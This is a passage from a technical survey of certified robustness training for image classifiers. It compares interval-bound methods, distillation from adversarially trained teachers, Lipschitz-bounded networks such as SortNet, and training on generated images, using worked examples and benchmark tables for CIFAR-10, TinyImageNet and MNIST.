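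In these experiments, De Bartolomeis and colleagues also added up the number of unstable neurons over all training epochs. The total rose with the radius and the alignment, and fell with the margin. They suggest that these neurons loosen the relaxation, so that training penalises the network for changes that no attacker could make. But they could not test this directly, because there is no way to change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else about a network fixed.

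A network with more unstable neurons does not always have a larger certifiability part, as the comparison of MTL-IBP with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 showed. The 2023 experiments compare one training method on tasks of different difficulty, while the benchmark compares several methods on the same task. A harder task may create more unstable neurons, but a training method that allows more of them can still produce a more accurate network.

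### Two concentric spheres

Nobody knows how much clean accuracy a classifier of photographs must lose to be robust. De Bartolomeis and colleagues therefore also used an artificial task for which the answer is known. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, and the label identifies the sphere. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs on 500 points and tested them on 10,000 new points.

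In the main setting, the ℓ2 radius is 5, the inner sphere has radius R, and the outer sphere has radius R + 20. A simple classifier chooses the inner sphere if the input's distance from the centre is below R + 10.

An attack of length 5 can change a point's distance from the centre by at most 5. Points from the inner sphere therefore stay within R + 5 of the centre, and points from the outer sphere stay at least R + 15 away. The classifier is right on every point with or without an attack, so robustness does not require any loss of accuracy in this task.

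De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with COAP at different radii and margins. COAP had higher error on both clean and attacked inputs, and the gap grew as the radius increased or the margin shrank. The same happened when they replaced the ℓ2 ball with an ℓ∞ box.

We can infer from the geometry of the spheres that COAP's additional error does not come from a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the task itself. COAP's relaxation may be stricter than true robustness requires, its loss may be harder to minimise, or a network of this size may be unable to combine an accurate boundary with tight bounds.

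The small number of training points also adds error. With about 250 points on each sphere, fewer than two on average lie within 45 degrees of a new point's direction from the centre, so the networks must interpolate the boundary between widely spaced points. Both methods use the same number of points, but the shortage may increase COAP's error more. Repeating the comparison with many more points would show how much of the gap between the methods remains.

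A two-dimensional example shows why a larger attack radius or a smaller margin makes the task harder. A ReLU network draws its boundary from straight pieces, and it needs more of them to fit the boundary into a narrower ring. Suppose the inner circle has radius 10 and the outer one radius 30. With an attack radius of 5, a robust boundary must stay between distances 15 and 25 from the centre, and a square fits into this ring. With an attack radius of 9, the ring runs only from 19 to 21, and a regular polygon needs at least eight sides to fit. If the attack radius is 5 but the outer circle has radius 22, the ring runs from 15 to 17, and the polygon needs at least seven sides.

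According to De Bartolomeis and colleagues, the number of unstable neurons grows because more sides mean more places where neurons switch on or off, and because the training points lie closer to those places relative to the attack radius. A loose relaxation can then cross the best robust boundary even where the true perturbation ball does not, and training moves the boundary although robustness does not require it.

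### From spheres to photographs

The certifiability part also grows with the radius in newer benchmarks, although the losses are smaller than in 2023. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified method in the 2023 study lost about 17 points of clean accuracy relative to adversarial training, while MTL-IBP loses 9.85. At 8/255, the corresponding losses are about 30 and 24.43 points. The networks and adversarial baselines differ, so better certified training may not explain the whole improvement. Tuning also matters, since CROWN-IBP lost about 20 points at 2/255 in the 2023 study but 12.34 after the search by Kaulen and colleagues.

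The margin is harder to apply to real pictures, because a smaller margin doesn't always come with a larger certifiability part. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures with different labels are 13.5 times as far apart as a radius of 2/255 requires, and MTL-IBP's certifiability part is 9.85 points. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the closest two digits with different labels are only 1.2 times as far apart as required, but the certifiability part is 0.69 points.

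The distance between raw pictures evidently leaves out much of what makes a boundary difficult to draw, since two photographs can differ greatly in individual colour values while the boundary between their classes has a complicated shape. Mao and colleagues list sufficient network capacity as a condition for a small loss, and give MNIST at 0.1 as an example. CNN7 can probably represent digits well even after interval training has restricted its weights, but it has less capacity to spare for photographs.

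On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified networks fail to certify many of the same images. Mao and colleagues found that none of their six certified methods could certify 93 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits at a radius of 0.1, and 452 at 0.3. These digits may lie unusually close to the boundary between classes. If so, the margin matters for individual images even though it does not predict the ranking of datasets.

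## How much of the certifiability part can better training remove?

People training a network can rarely choose the images or the radius, but they can choose the loss. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP still has a certifiability part of 9.85 points. Two methods from 2026 try to reduce it further by having the certifiable network learn from an adversarially trained one. All of these methods treat adversarial training and interval training as two ends of one family of losses.

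### From the attack loss to the interval loss

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) calls a loss "expressive" if it rises continuously from the attack loss, which is too low, to the interval loss, which is too high, as a parameter α goes from 0 to 1.

MTL-IBP belongs to this family, with α as the weight written as τ earlier: the attack loss counts 1 − α and the interval loss α. CC-IBP mixes the network's scores first and computes the loss only once. Let z_attack be the correct class's lead over a rival on the attacked picture, and z_low the lower limit that interval bounds give for that lead. Then

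L_CC = L( (1 − α) · z_attack + α · z_low )

Suppose there are two classes, the lead under attack is 2, the interval limit is −20 and α is 0.01. The usual loss for a lead z is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.13 for the attack and 20 for the intervals. MTL-IBP's loss is 0.99 · 0.13 + 0.01 · 20 = 0.33. CC-IBP's mixed lead is 1.98 − 0.20 = 1.78, and its loss is 0.16.

The same α can therefore weight the bounds differently in MTL-IBP and CC-IBP. In this example, MTL-IBP's loss is about a twelfth as sensitive to a small change in z_low as to the same change in z_attack. For CC-IBP the ratio is always α / (1 − α), which is 1/99 here. The tuned values are consistent with this difference. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Alessandro De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses a smaller α for MTL-IBP (0.004) than for CC-IBP (0.01).

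SABR changes the region instead of the formula. It moves the attacked picture back towards the original and computes interval bounds for a box of radius α · ε around it. Suppose ε is 8 brightness steps, α is 0.7, and the attack has raised a colour value from 120 to 128. SABR moves the value back to 122.4 and computes bounds for values from 116.8 to 128, instead of the full range from 112 to 128. The box shrinks to the attacked picture at α = 0 and grows to the full ε-ball at α = 1.

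When α < 1, these losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy as α falls

In the benchmark's results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, nearly half of the difference in clean accuracy between adversarial training (α = 0) and interval training (α = 1) arises between α = 0 and α = 0.01, the value used for MTL-IBP. The networks also differ in other settings, however.

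In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis and colleagues varied α more systematically, training TinyImageNet networks with eight values between 0.05 and 0.0005. They used their own method, AD-CERT, which has the same structure as MTL-IBP. Clean and attacked accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then collapsed, as Mao and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10.

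Lowering α makes the interval bounds constrain training less. The network can then become more robust, so attacked accuracy rises, but the bounds loosen and the verification gap grows. As α falls, certified accuracy peaks where the gap starts to grow faster than attacked accuracy. When α is above that value, lowering it improves clean, attacked and certified accuracy.

Some published networks were trained with α above the peak, and lowering it raised both clean and certified accuracy without a new method. On TinyImageNet, the 2023 paper set α to 0.01 for CC-IBP, and its best network by any method had 38.71% clean and 26.18% certified accuracy. De Palma lowered α to 0.003 and obtained 41.28% and 26.53%. On ImageNet64, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005 gave 25.94% clean and 13.69% certified accuracy, compared with 22.73% and 13.30% for the best earlier network.

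There seems to be much less room to lower α at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where De Palma's settings are 0.5 for MTL-IBP and CC-IBP and 0.7 for SABR.

### Interval losses when nobody needs a proof

If attacked accuracy rises as α falls, an interval loss might seem useless to anyone who only wants to resist attacks. Yet De Palma, Durand and colleagues used one to prevent the abrupt failure of adversarial training with single-step attacks. The simplest such attack is

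x_attacked = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

The attack reaches the worst point in the ball if the loss changes at a constant rate across it. It can fail if the network bends sharply inside the ball, because the gradient at x can then give the wrong direction. Narrow interval bounds limit such bending.

Their loss was Exp-IBP, a third member of the family, which multiplies the attack and interval losses instead of adding them. In a few settings, Exp-IBP with single-step attacks matched or beat adversarial training with five-step PGD, and the networks were also easy to verify. A penalty called ForwAbs also prevented the failure. It imitates the interval loss with less computation and requires one extra evaluation of the network.

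They also measured the interval loss of ordinary adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that it was lower when training used more attack steps. As the radius grew, the loss fell for five-step and ten-step PGD but rose for a single-step method. Training with strong attacks therefore tightens the bounds slightly, but not nearly enough for a verifier to certify many images.

These experiments measured accuracy under attack. They show that a network can be easy to verify and at least as robust as one trained with moderately strong attacks, but clean accuracy may still differ.

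### Copying a teacher's features

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It is usually used to compress a large network into a small one, but here both are CNN7s (with a slightly wider final stage on ImageNet64), and the teacher was adversarially trained. The aim is for the student to learn some of what the teacher has learned while an interval loss keeps the student verifiable.

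De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks' features, the values that enter the last layer. CNN7 has 512 of them on CIFAR-10. For feature i, let tᵢ be the teacher's value on the clean picture, hᵢ the student's value on the attacked picture, and lᵢ and uᵢ the student's interval limits. CC-Dist forms a narrower interval with the same α as in CC-IBP:

lowᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ + α · lᵢ

upᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ + α · uᵢ

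and adds the larger squared distance from the teacher's value to the loss:

L_CC-Dist = L_CC + β · sum over i of max[ (lowᵢ − tᵢ)², (upᵢ − tᵢ)² ]

De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features, so the added term is five times the average squared distance.

Suppose the teacher's value is 2, the student's value under attack is 1.8, and the interval limits are 0 and 6. With α = 0.01, the narrower interval runs from 1.78 to 1.84, and the squared distance is about 0.05. With α = 0.5, it runs from 0.9 to 3.9, and the squared distance is 3.61. The student therefore mainly learns to match the teacher under attack when α is small, while most of the penalty comes from the width of the student's bounds when α is large.

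De Palma trained CC-IBP and CC-Dist with the same code, six times each, to isolate the effect of the teacher. The table gives the average accuracies. The last column is calculated from them, with the teacher as the adversarial baseline.

| Data and radius | Teacher, clean | CC-IBP, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified | Certifiability part, CC-IBP → CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 8.40 → 6.64 |
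| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 24.03 → 22.98 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 5.87 → 3.32 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 | 13.89 → 11.68 |

Distillation removes 43% of the certifiability part on TinyImageNet, 21% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 16% on ImageNet64, and also raises certified accuracy. At 8/255 it removes only 4%, and the change in certified accuracy could be due to chance. Adding a teacher to MTL-IBP, SABR and IBP-R gave similar gains of 1.4 to 3.1 points in clean accuracy at the small radii.

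The student's certified accuracy depends on the teacher's robustness. With a teacher from standard training, a CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 reached 81.48% clean accuracy, about the same as with the robust teacher, but its certified accuracy was 62.52%, lower than without any teacher. A more accurate teacher does not always help. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a PreActResNet18, a larger network with 50.90% clean accuracy, and its student had lower clean and certified accuracy than the student of the CNN7 teacher. However, the larger teacher had trained for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the CNN7.

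Part of the gain requires longer verification. De Palma estimates that verifying an image from CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes about 11 seconds for CC-Dist and 7 for CC-IBP, compared with 28 and 16 seconds on TinyImageNet.

### The gain on TinyImageNet

The improvement on TinyImageNet looks much larger when compared with the benchmark's MTL-IBP network, which has 35.97% clean and 27.73% certified accuracy. The best-documented CC-Dist network has 43.78% and 27.88%. Measured from the 46.78% clean accuracy of the benchmark's adversarially trained network, the certifiability part shrinks from 10.81 points to 3.00, a 72% reduction with no loss of certified accuracy.

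The teacher is responsible for only some of this gain. CC-IBP without a teacher, in De Palma's code and with the smaller α, has 41.28% clean accuracy, which accounts for 5.31 of the 7.81 points, but its certified accuracy is 1.20 points lower than MTL-IBP's. Adding the teacher and using a slightly larger α contributes the other 2.50 points and makes up the lost certified accuracy.

Careful tuning can achieve nearly as much. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist is only 1.68 points of clean accuracy and 0.46 points of certified accuracy ahead of the SABR network that Kaulen and colleagues found, which was trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their SABR network is about level with CC-Dist, with 0.41 points more clean accuracy and 0.49 points less certified accuracy. De Palma, like Kaulen and colleagues, chose settings on the test images, so the reported accuracies of all these networks are somewhat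 too high.

### Copying a teacher's output

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's final output instead of its features. Let p be the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the classes on the clean picture, and q those that the student assigns on the attacked picture. The loss is

L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · sum over classes of p · ln(p / q) + α · L(interval bounds)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Melis and colleagues prove that minimising it is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. AD-CERT is therefore MTL-IBP with softer labels in the attack loss.

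With softer labels, the attack loss is lowest at a finite lead. If the label is simply "cat", the loss keeps falling as the lead of "cat" grows. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 9%, the ideal lead of "cat" over "dog" is ln(0.90 / 0.09), or about 2.3, and a larger lead increases the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes training smoother. The interval term still uses the ordinary label, however, so a larger lead keeps reducing it.

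The table compares each AD-CERT network with its teacher.

| Data and radius | Teacher, clean | AD-CERT, clean | Change in clean accuracy | Change in attacked accuracy | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 99.25 | −0.22 | −0.42 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | −0.58 | +0.81 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | −9.46 | −4.02 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | −19.86 | −5.30 | 35.84 |
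| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | −6.72 | −2.02 | 28.19 |

In every row except 8/255, the teacher is the benchmark's PGD network, so the change in clean accuracy is directly comparable to MTL-IBP's certifiability part. AD-CERT reduces that part from 9.85 to 9.46 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 10.81 to 6.72 points on TinyImageNet, with slightly higher certified accuracy in both cases.

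At 8/255, AD-CERT's certifiability part is 25.02 points when measured against the benchmark's PGD network (78.71% clean accuracy), which is no improvement on MTL-IBP's 24.43. The 19.86-point figure is lower because it is measured against AD-CERT's teacher, an EDAC network trained for 30 epochs, whose clean accuracy is unusually low. Over three random starts, clean accuracy averages 53.76% for AD-CERT and 53.54% for MTL-IBP, and this difference is well within the variation between runs. AD-CERT's average certified accuracy is 0.73 points higher.

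Melis and colleagues also trained students on CIFAR-10 without the certified components, and the results show that distillation itself does not cause the loss. At 2/255, AD-CERT has 88.64% clean accuracy without its interval term, practically the same as the teacher, and 79.21% with α = 0.01. At 8/255, where the teacher has 78.95%, AD-CERT has 77.08% without the interval term and 53.49% with α = 0.5. Adding the certified components to CC-Dist similarly lowers clean accuracy by 8.48 points at the smaller radius and 24.63 at the larger one. A CNN7 can thus nearly match the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CNN7 until it also has to keep its interval bounds narrow. If removing the certified components also changed the initial weights or the attack radius, part of each drop is due to those changes.

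### Two sets of results for CC-Dist

Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in the benchmark's code, with the same teacher, settings and verifier as for AD-CERT. Their CC-Dist networks certify far fewer pictures than De Palma's at the two small radii. Each table cell gives clean, attacked and certified accuracy.

| Data and radius | AD-CERT | CC-Dist, retrained | CC-Dist, original |
|---|---|---|---|
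| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 68.38 / 65.20 | 81.04 / 69.97 / 59.80 | 81.55 / 70.71 / 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49 / 36.46 / 35.60 | 54.32 / 35.69 / 34.55 | 55.13 / 36.80 / 35.52 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38 / 30.68 / 27.68 | 43.79 / 32.66 / 23.57 | 43.78 / 32.30 / 27.88 |

At the small radii, the retrained networks come close to the originals in clean and attacked accuracy, but their certified accuracy is lower. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verification gap is 10.17 points for the retrained network and 6.11 for the original. On TinyImageNet, the gaps are 9.09 and 4.42 points.

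The teacher, the handling of batch normalisation and the loss on clean pictures could each make the retrained networks harder to verify. The value of α and the penalty on large weights were the same as De Palma's. Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference, and they tested four teachers at 8/255. CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81%, and AD-CERT did better than it with every teacher. Melis and colleagues did not repeat the test at 2/255 or on TinyImageNet, where the shortfall is four times as large. The two code bases also handle batch normalisation differently, and on TinyImageNet the retrained network's training included the loss on clean pictures, with a weight of 0.3, which De Palma's method leaves out.

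The verifiers also differ. De Palma allowed OVAL 600 seconds per image, while Melis and colleagues allowed the branch-and-bound stage of α,β-CROWN 400 seconds. Swapping one branch-and-bound verifier for another barely changed the results in the benchmark, so the choice of verifier probably explains little of a shortfall of more than four points. Running α,β-CROWN on the sample networks De Palma has published would show how much it explains.

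In De Palma's comparison, distilling features worked better than distilling output scores. In that code, CC-Dist, which distills features, reached 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255, against 80.61% and 63.65% for distilling output scores. But the output-score test used a different loss from AD-CERT's, one that compared the teacher with a mixture of the student's attacked scores and interval limits, and it kept the attack loss on ordinary labels.

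Each method therefore did better in code and settings chosen for it. The retrained CC-Dist networks also have higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT's, so the two methods are at different points on the trade-off. With a larger α, CC-Dist might give up some of its extra clean accuracy for more proofs, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the difference. The 3.00 points on TinyImageNet remain a result from one code base until someone traces both trade-off curves with equal effort. However, the SABR network of Kaulen and colleagues makes a figure below 5 points credible.

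### The stall at 8/255

The next table lists the methods chronologically. The baseline is always the benchmark's PGD networks. Certified accuracy is in brackets, and the CC-Dist figures are De Palma's.

| Data and radius | IBP | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 21.18 (55.99) | 9.85 (64.41) | 7.12 (64.60) | 9.46 (65.08) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 20.01 (19.82) | 10.81 (27.73) | 3.00 (27.88) | 6.72 (28.19) |
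| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30.20 (35.28) | 24.43 (35.41) | 23.58 (35.52) | 25.02 (35.84) |

Better training has removed about two thirds of IBP's certifiability part on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 85% on TinyImageNet, and certified accuracy rose by more than 8 points on both. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it has removed only 22%, and certified accuracy has barely changed. The search by Kaulen and colleagues showed that some of that 22% only reflects poor tuning of the IBP network.

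The values of α may explain this. At 2/255, training needs only a small interval component, because branch and bound can complete most proofs even with loose bounds. The networks can therefore stay close to the adversarial end of the family, where clean accuracy is high. At 8/255, a verifier needs much tighter bounds to finish. With α at 0.5, the student has to be very different from its teacher, and De Palma suggests that this is why the teacher helps so little.

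A stronger verifier could not add much to these networks. AD-CERT's average verification gap at 8/255 is 0.97 points, so nearly every picture that survives the attacks already has a proof. De Palma's teacher is ahead of its CC-Dist student by 23.03 points on clean pictures but by only 4.82 under attack. As with MTL-IBP, the student mostly lacks clean accuracy on pictures where neither network is robust. In principle, a network could label those pictures correctly without a proof and lose no certified accuracy. But the interval loss applies to every training picture, including those the network will never be able to certify, and may use up capacity on them. A larger weight on the clean loss relieves this somewhat, but the network then loses certificates on other pictures.

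De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius. The evidence is indirect. SortNet, which uses a different architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, has about the same clean accuracy as CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (54.84%) but a higher certified accuracy (40.39%).

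## Do networks with a built-in sensitivity limit pay the same price?

SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 4.55 percentage points higher than that of the best ReLU network in the previous comparison, and it doesn't need branch and bound. It is a Lipschitz-bounded network, so its scores can't change faster than a fixed rate as the picture changes. If the top class leads by more than any attack within the radius could remove, the label can't change. The difficulty is in designing the network rather than verifying it, because every layer has to respect the limit.

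### A certificate from the top two scores

A network F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which, for any two pictures x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The network can therefore magnify a change in its input by at most a factor of L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use a known L to calculate a certified radius from the gap between the top two scores.

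Suppose that L is at most 1 and that both sides use the ℓ2 norm. An attack of length ε then changes the scores by a vector v of length at most ε. The lead of the top class a over a rival b shrinks by v_b − v_a. Since (v_b − v_a)² + (v_a + v_b)² = 2(v_a² + v_b²), we have

v_b − v_a ≤ √2 · √(v_a² + v_b²) ≤ √2 · ε

The top class therefore stays ahead as long as

ε < (top score − second score) / √2

For example, suppose "cat" scores 2.0 and "dog" scores 1.7, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The lead is 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3 / 1.414 = 0.212. The usual ℓ2 test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.141, so this picture is certified at that radius but not at twice that radius. A larger radius can't be proved from the two scores alone, because lowering "cat" by 0.15 and raising "dog" by 0.15 produces a tie with a change of length 0.212. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every score can move by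 ε, so the certified radius is half the lead, or 0.15.

Computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SortNet, reports certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 8 seconds, while Kaulen and colleagues needed 47 seconds per picture for MTL-IBP at 2/255.

### The restriction on layers

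Ordinary ReLU networks have a Lipschitz constant too, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants is easy but can greatly overestimate it. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 10 · 10 = 100. This makes the certified radius a hundred times smaller than the true constant would give.

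Lipschitz-bounded networks usually keep every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. For the ℓ2 norm, most use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. No layer can stretch a direction that the next one shrinks, so the product of the layers' constants is much closer to the network's true Lipschitz constant than it would be with unconstrained weights.

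This rules out many useful layers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a convolution that filters each channel of a picture separately and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and perhaps flip the sign of its values, so it can't detect an edge or blur a patch. Attention, the main component of transformer networks, has no straightforward Lipschitz limit.

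### The same decisions with smaller scores

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that a limit on sensitivity need not limit accuracy. Dividing all of any trained network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that picks the same class for every picture, so its accuracy and true robustness are unchanged.

The certificates may still be too small to be useful. If L was 1,000 and the correct class led by 50, the lead is now 0.05, and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.035, a quarter of 36/255. Larger certificates require a different function that makes the same decisions.

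For two classes, the best such function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Moving an input by ε changes this distance by at most ε, so the function is 1-Lipschitz. Its absolute value is exactly the radius within which the label cannot change. If the function were built from an adversarially trained classifier's boundary, it would keep the classifier's clean accuracy and certify every input on which the classifier is robust, so the certifiability part of the accuracy loss would be zero.

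Béthune and colleagues extend their results to more than two classes. Suitable 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but as with the universal approximation theorem for intervals, the network may have to be very large, and training may not produce it.

### The loss function and the trade-off

In practice, the loss decides how a 1-Lipschitz network uses its limited sensitivity. For two classes, the usual loss is

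ln(1 + e^(−τ·m))

where m is the score in favour of the correct class, negative if the network is wrong, and τ is a setting called the temperature. An ordinary network can make up for any τ by scaling its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't.

At the default τ = 1, raising m from 0.2 to 0.4 on a correctly classified picture lowers the loss by 0.085, while correcting a mistake by raising m from −0.01 to 0.01 lowers it by only 0.010. Training therefore widens the lead on easy pictures at the expense of hard ones. At τ = 100, widening the lead on the correct picture has practically no effect on the loss, while correcting the mistake lowers it by 1, so training concentrates on mistakes.

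As τ approaches zero, only the average of m matters. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the highest average can be barely better than a coin toss, even if the classes don't overlap. They attribute part of these networks' reputation for poor accuracy to the default τ. With better settings, a 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 3 points below the standard CNN7. But that network was tuned for accuracy. With each loss they tried, settings that increased robustness eventually lowered clean accuracy.

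### SortNet and the ℓ∞ norm

Under the ℓ∞ norm, a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz only if the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most 1. A neuron can then do little more than average its inputs, so even a logical OR is hard to compute. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if any input is 1. If only one input is 1, the average is 0.01, which is hardly different from 0.

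Zhang and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any non-constant rule that depends only on how many of d binary inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which such networks can't certify a radius above 1/(2d), regardless of their size or activation function. With 100 inputs, that limit is 0.005. A 1-Lipschitz classifier with a radius of 0.5 exists for the same dataset, because any two different data points differ by 1 in at least one input.

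Taking the maximum solves the OR task, and it is 1-Lipschitz, since the largest input can't change by more than ε if no input does. SortNet builds on this. Each neuron shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them up with the weights

(1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Sorting would make training slow, so the network instead drops each input with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The second-largest input is then the maximum with probability ρ(1 − ρ), which is its weight in the sum, and the same holds for the others. On average, the shortcut gives the right result.

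The table compares SortNet with MTL-IBP. The baseline for both is the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained CNN7, so SortNet's certifiability part also includes the effect of changing the architecture.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet, clean / certified | MTL-IBP, clean / certified | Certifiability part, SortNet | Certifiability part, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01 / 98.14 | 99.18 / 98.37 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
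| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 20.95 | 9.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 23.87 | 24.43 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 21.09 | 10.81 |

The SortNet networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet end in two ordinary layers, which Zhang and colleagues certified with interval bounds. Without those layers, SortNet has 65.96% clean and 56.67% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

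At 8/255, SortNet loses about as much clean accuracy as MTL-IBP, but its certified accuracy is 4.98 points higher. SortNet's certified accuracy also exceeds the PGD network's attacked accuracy of 35.93%, so SortNet is definitely more robust than the PGD network. The stall at about 35% is therefore not a limit for every certifiable network.

At 2/255, SortNet loses more than twice as much accuracy to certifiability as MTL-IBP does. A better verifier could recover at most 0.89 points of that loss, because SortNet certifies 56.94% of images and withstands a 100-step PGD attack on 57.83%. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from what the network has learned. One possible cause is that SortNet has no convolutions. Its CIFAR-10 version uses fully connected layers of 5,120 neurons, and Zhang and colleagues leave a design better suited to images as an open question. ReLU networks also benefit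 more from branch and bound at this radius.

### Training on generated pictures

In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested whether more training images would help. They took the extra images from a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In each epoch, 70% of the images were generated and 30% were real.

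They trained four kinds of Lipschitz-bounded network. ℓ∞-dist Net is a forerunner of SortNet that uses only the maximum, while GloroNet and LOT are convolutional networks for the ℓ2 norm. The table gives the version of each with the highest certified accuracy.

| Network and radius | Real pictures only, clean / certified | With generated pictures, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.34 / 34.25 | 62.02 / 37.53 |
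| SortNet, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.38 / 39.72 | 54.75 / 41.78 |
| GloroNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 79.33 / 65.21 | 80.28 / 68.12 |
| LOT, ℓ2 36/255 | 77.21 / 64.53 | 81.42 / 69.05 |

LOT's 69.05% was 3.95 points above the best result on a public ranking of certified networks, and SortNet's 41.78% was 1.39 points above its own published figure. Altstidl and colleagues acknowledge that another network trained on generated pictures had already reached 70.1% at the ℓ2 radius. They ran each configuration only once and estimate that small changes, such as a different random start, can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so SortNet's gain is only slightly above that range.

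ℓ∞-dist Net gained the most clean accuracy. At 62.02%, its certifiability part would be 16.69 points, far below MTL-IBP's 24.43, but the PGD baseline had no generated pictures. Adversarial training benefits from them too, so a fair baseline would probably be higher.

Very large amounts of data helped adversarial training more than certified training. Certified accuracy hardly improved beyond one million generated images, whatever the network's size. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, increasing the number of images from one million to 100 million improved two large networks by 2.65 and 2.52 points.

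A theorem by Béthune and colleagues suggests a reason. For networks with a fixed Lipschitz limit, the lowest achievable training loss converges to the lowest achievable loss on new pictures as the training set grows. Once the two are close, adding pictures helps little, and further gains have to come from a larger network, longer training or a better method. Altstidl and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, but their SortNet results fit it. Without generated pictures, removing dropout widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.16 to 12.89 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. With generated pictures, the version without dropout performed better.

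MTL-IBP did not benefit at all. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy fell from 35.08% with real pictures alone to 32.04% with 100,000 generated ones and to 0% with five million. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose from 53.69% to 94.60%, higher than the standard CNN7's. (The paper's caption has the two measures the other way round, which can't be right, because certified accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy.)

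Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP can't benefit from generated data, but the training schedule could be at fault. Clean accuracy was 94.60%, which suggests that the interval loss had stopped influencing training. Doubling the number of epochs also delayed the collapse. With 200,000 generated pictures, certified accuracy was 21.07% after 260 epochs and 33.05% after 520, although the first figure covers only the pictures verified within 24 hours.

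### The largest ℓ2 networks

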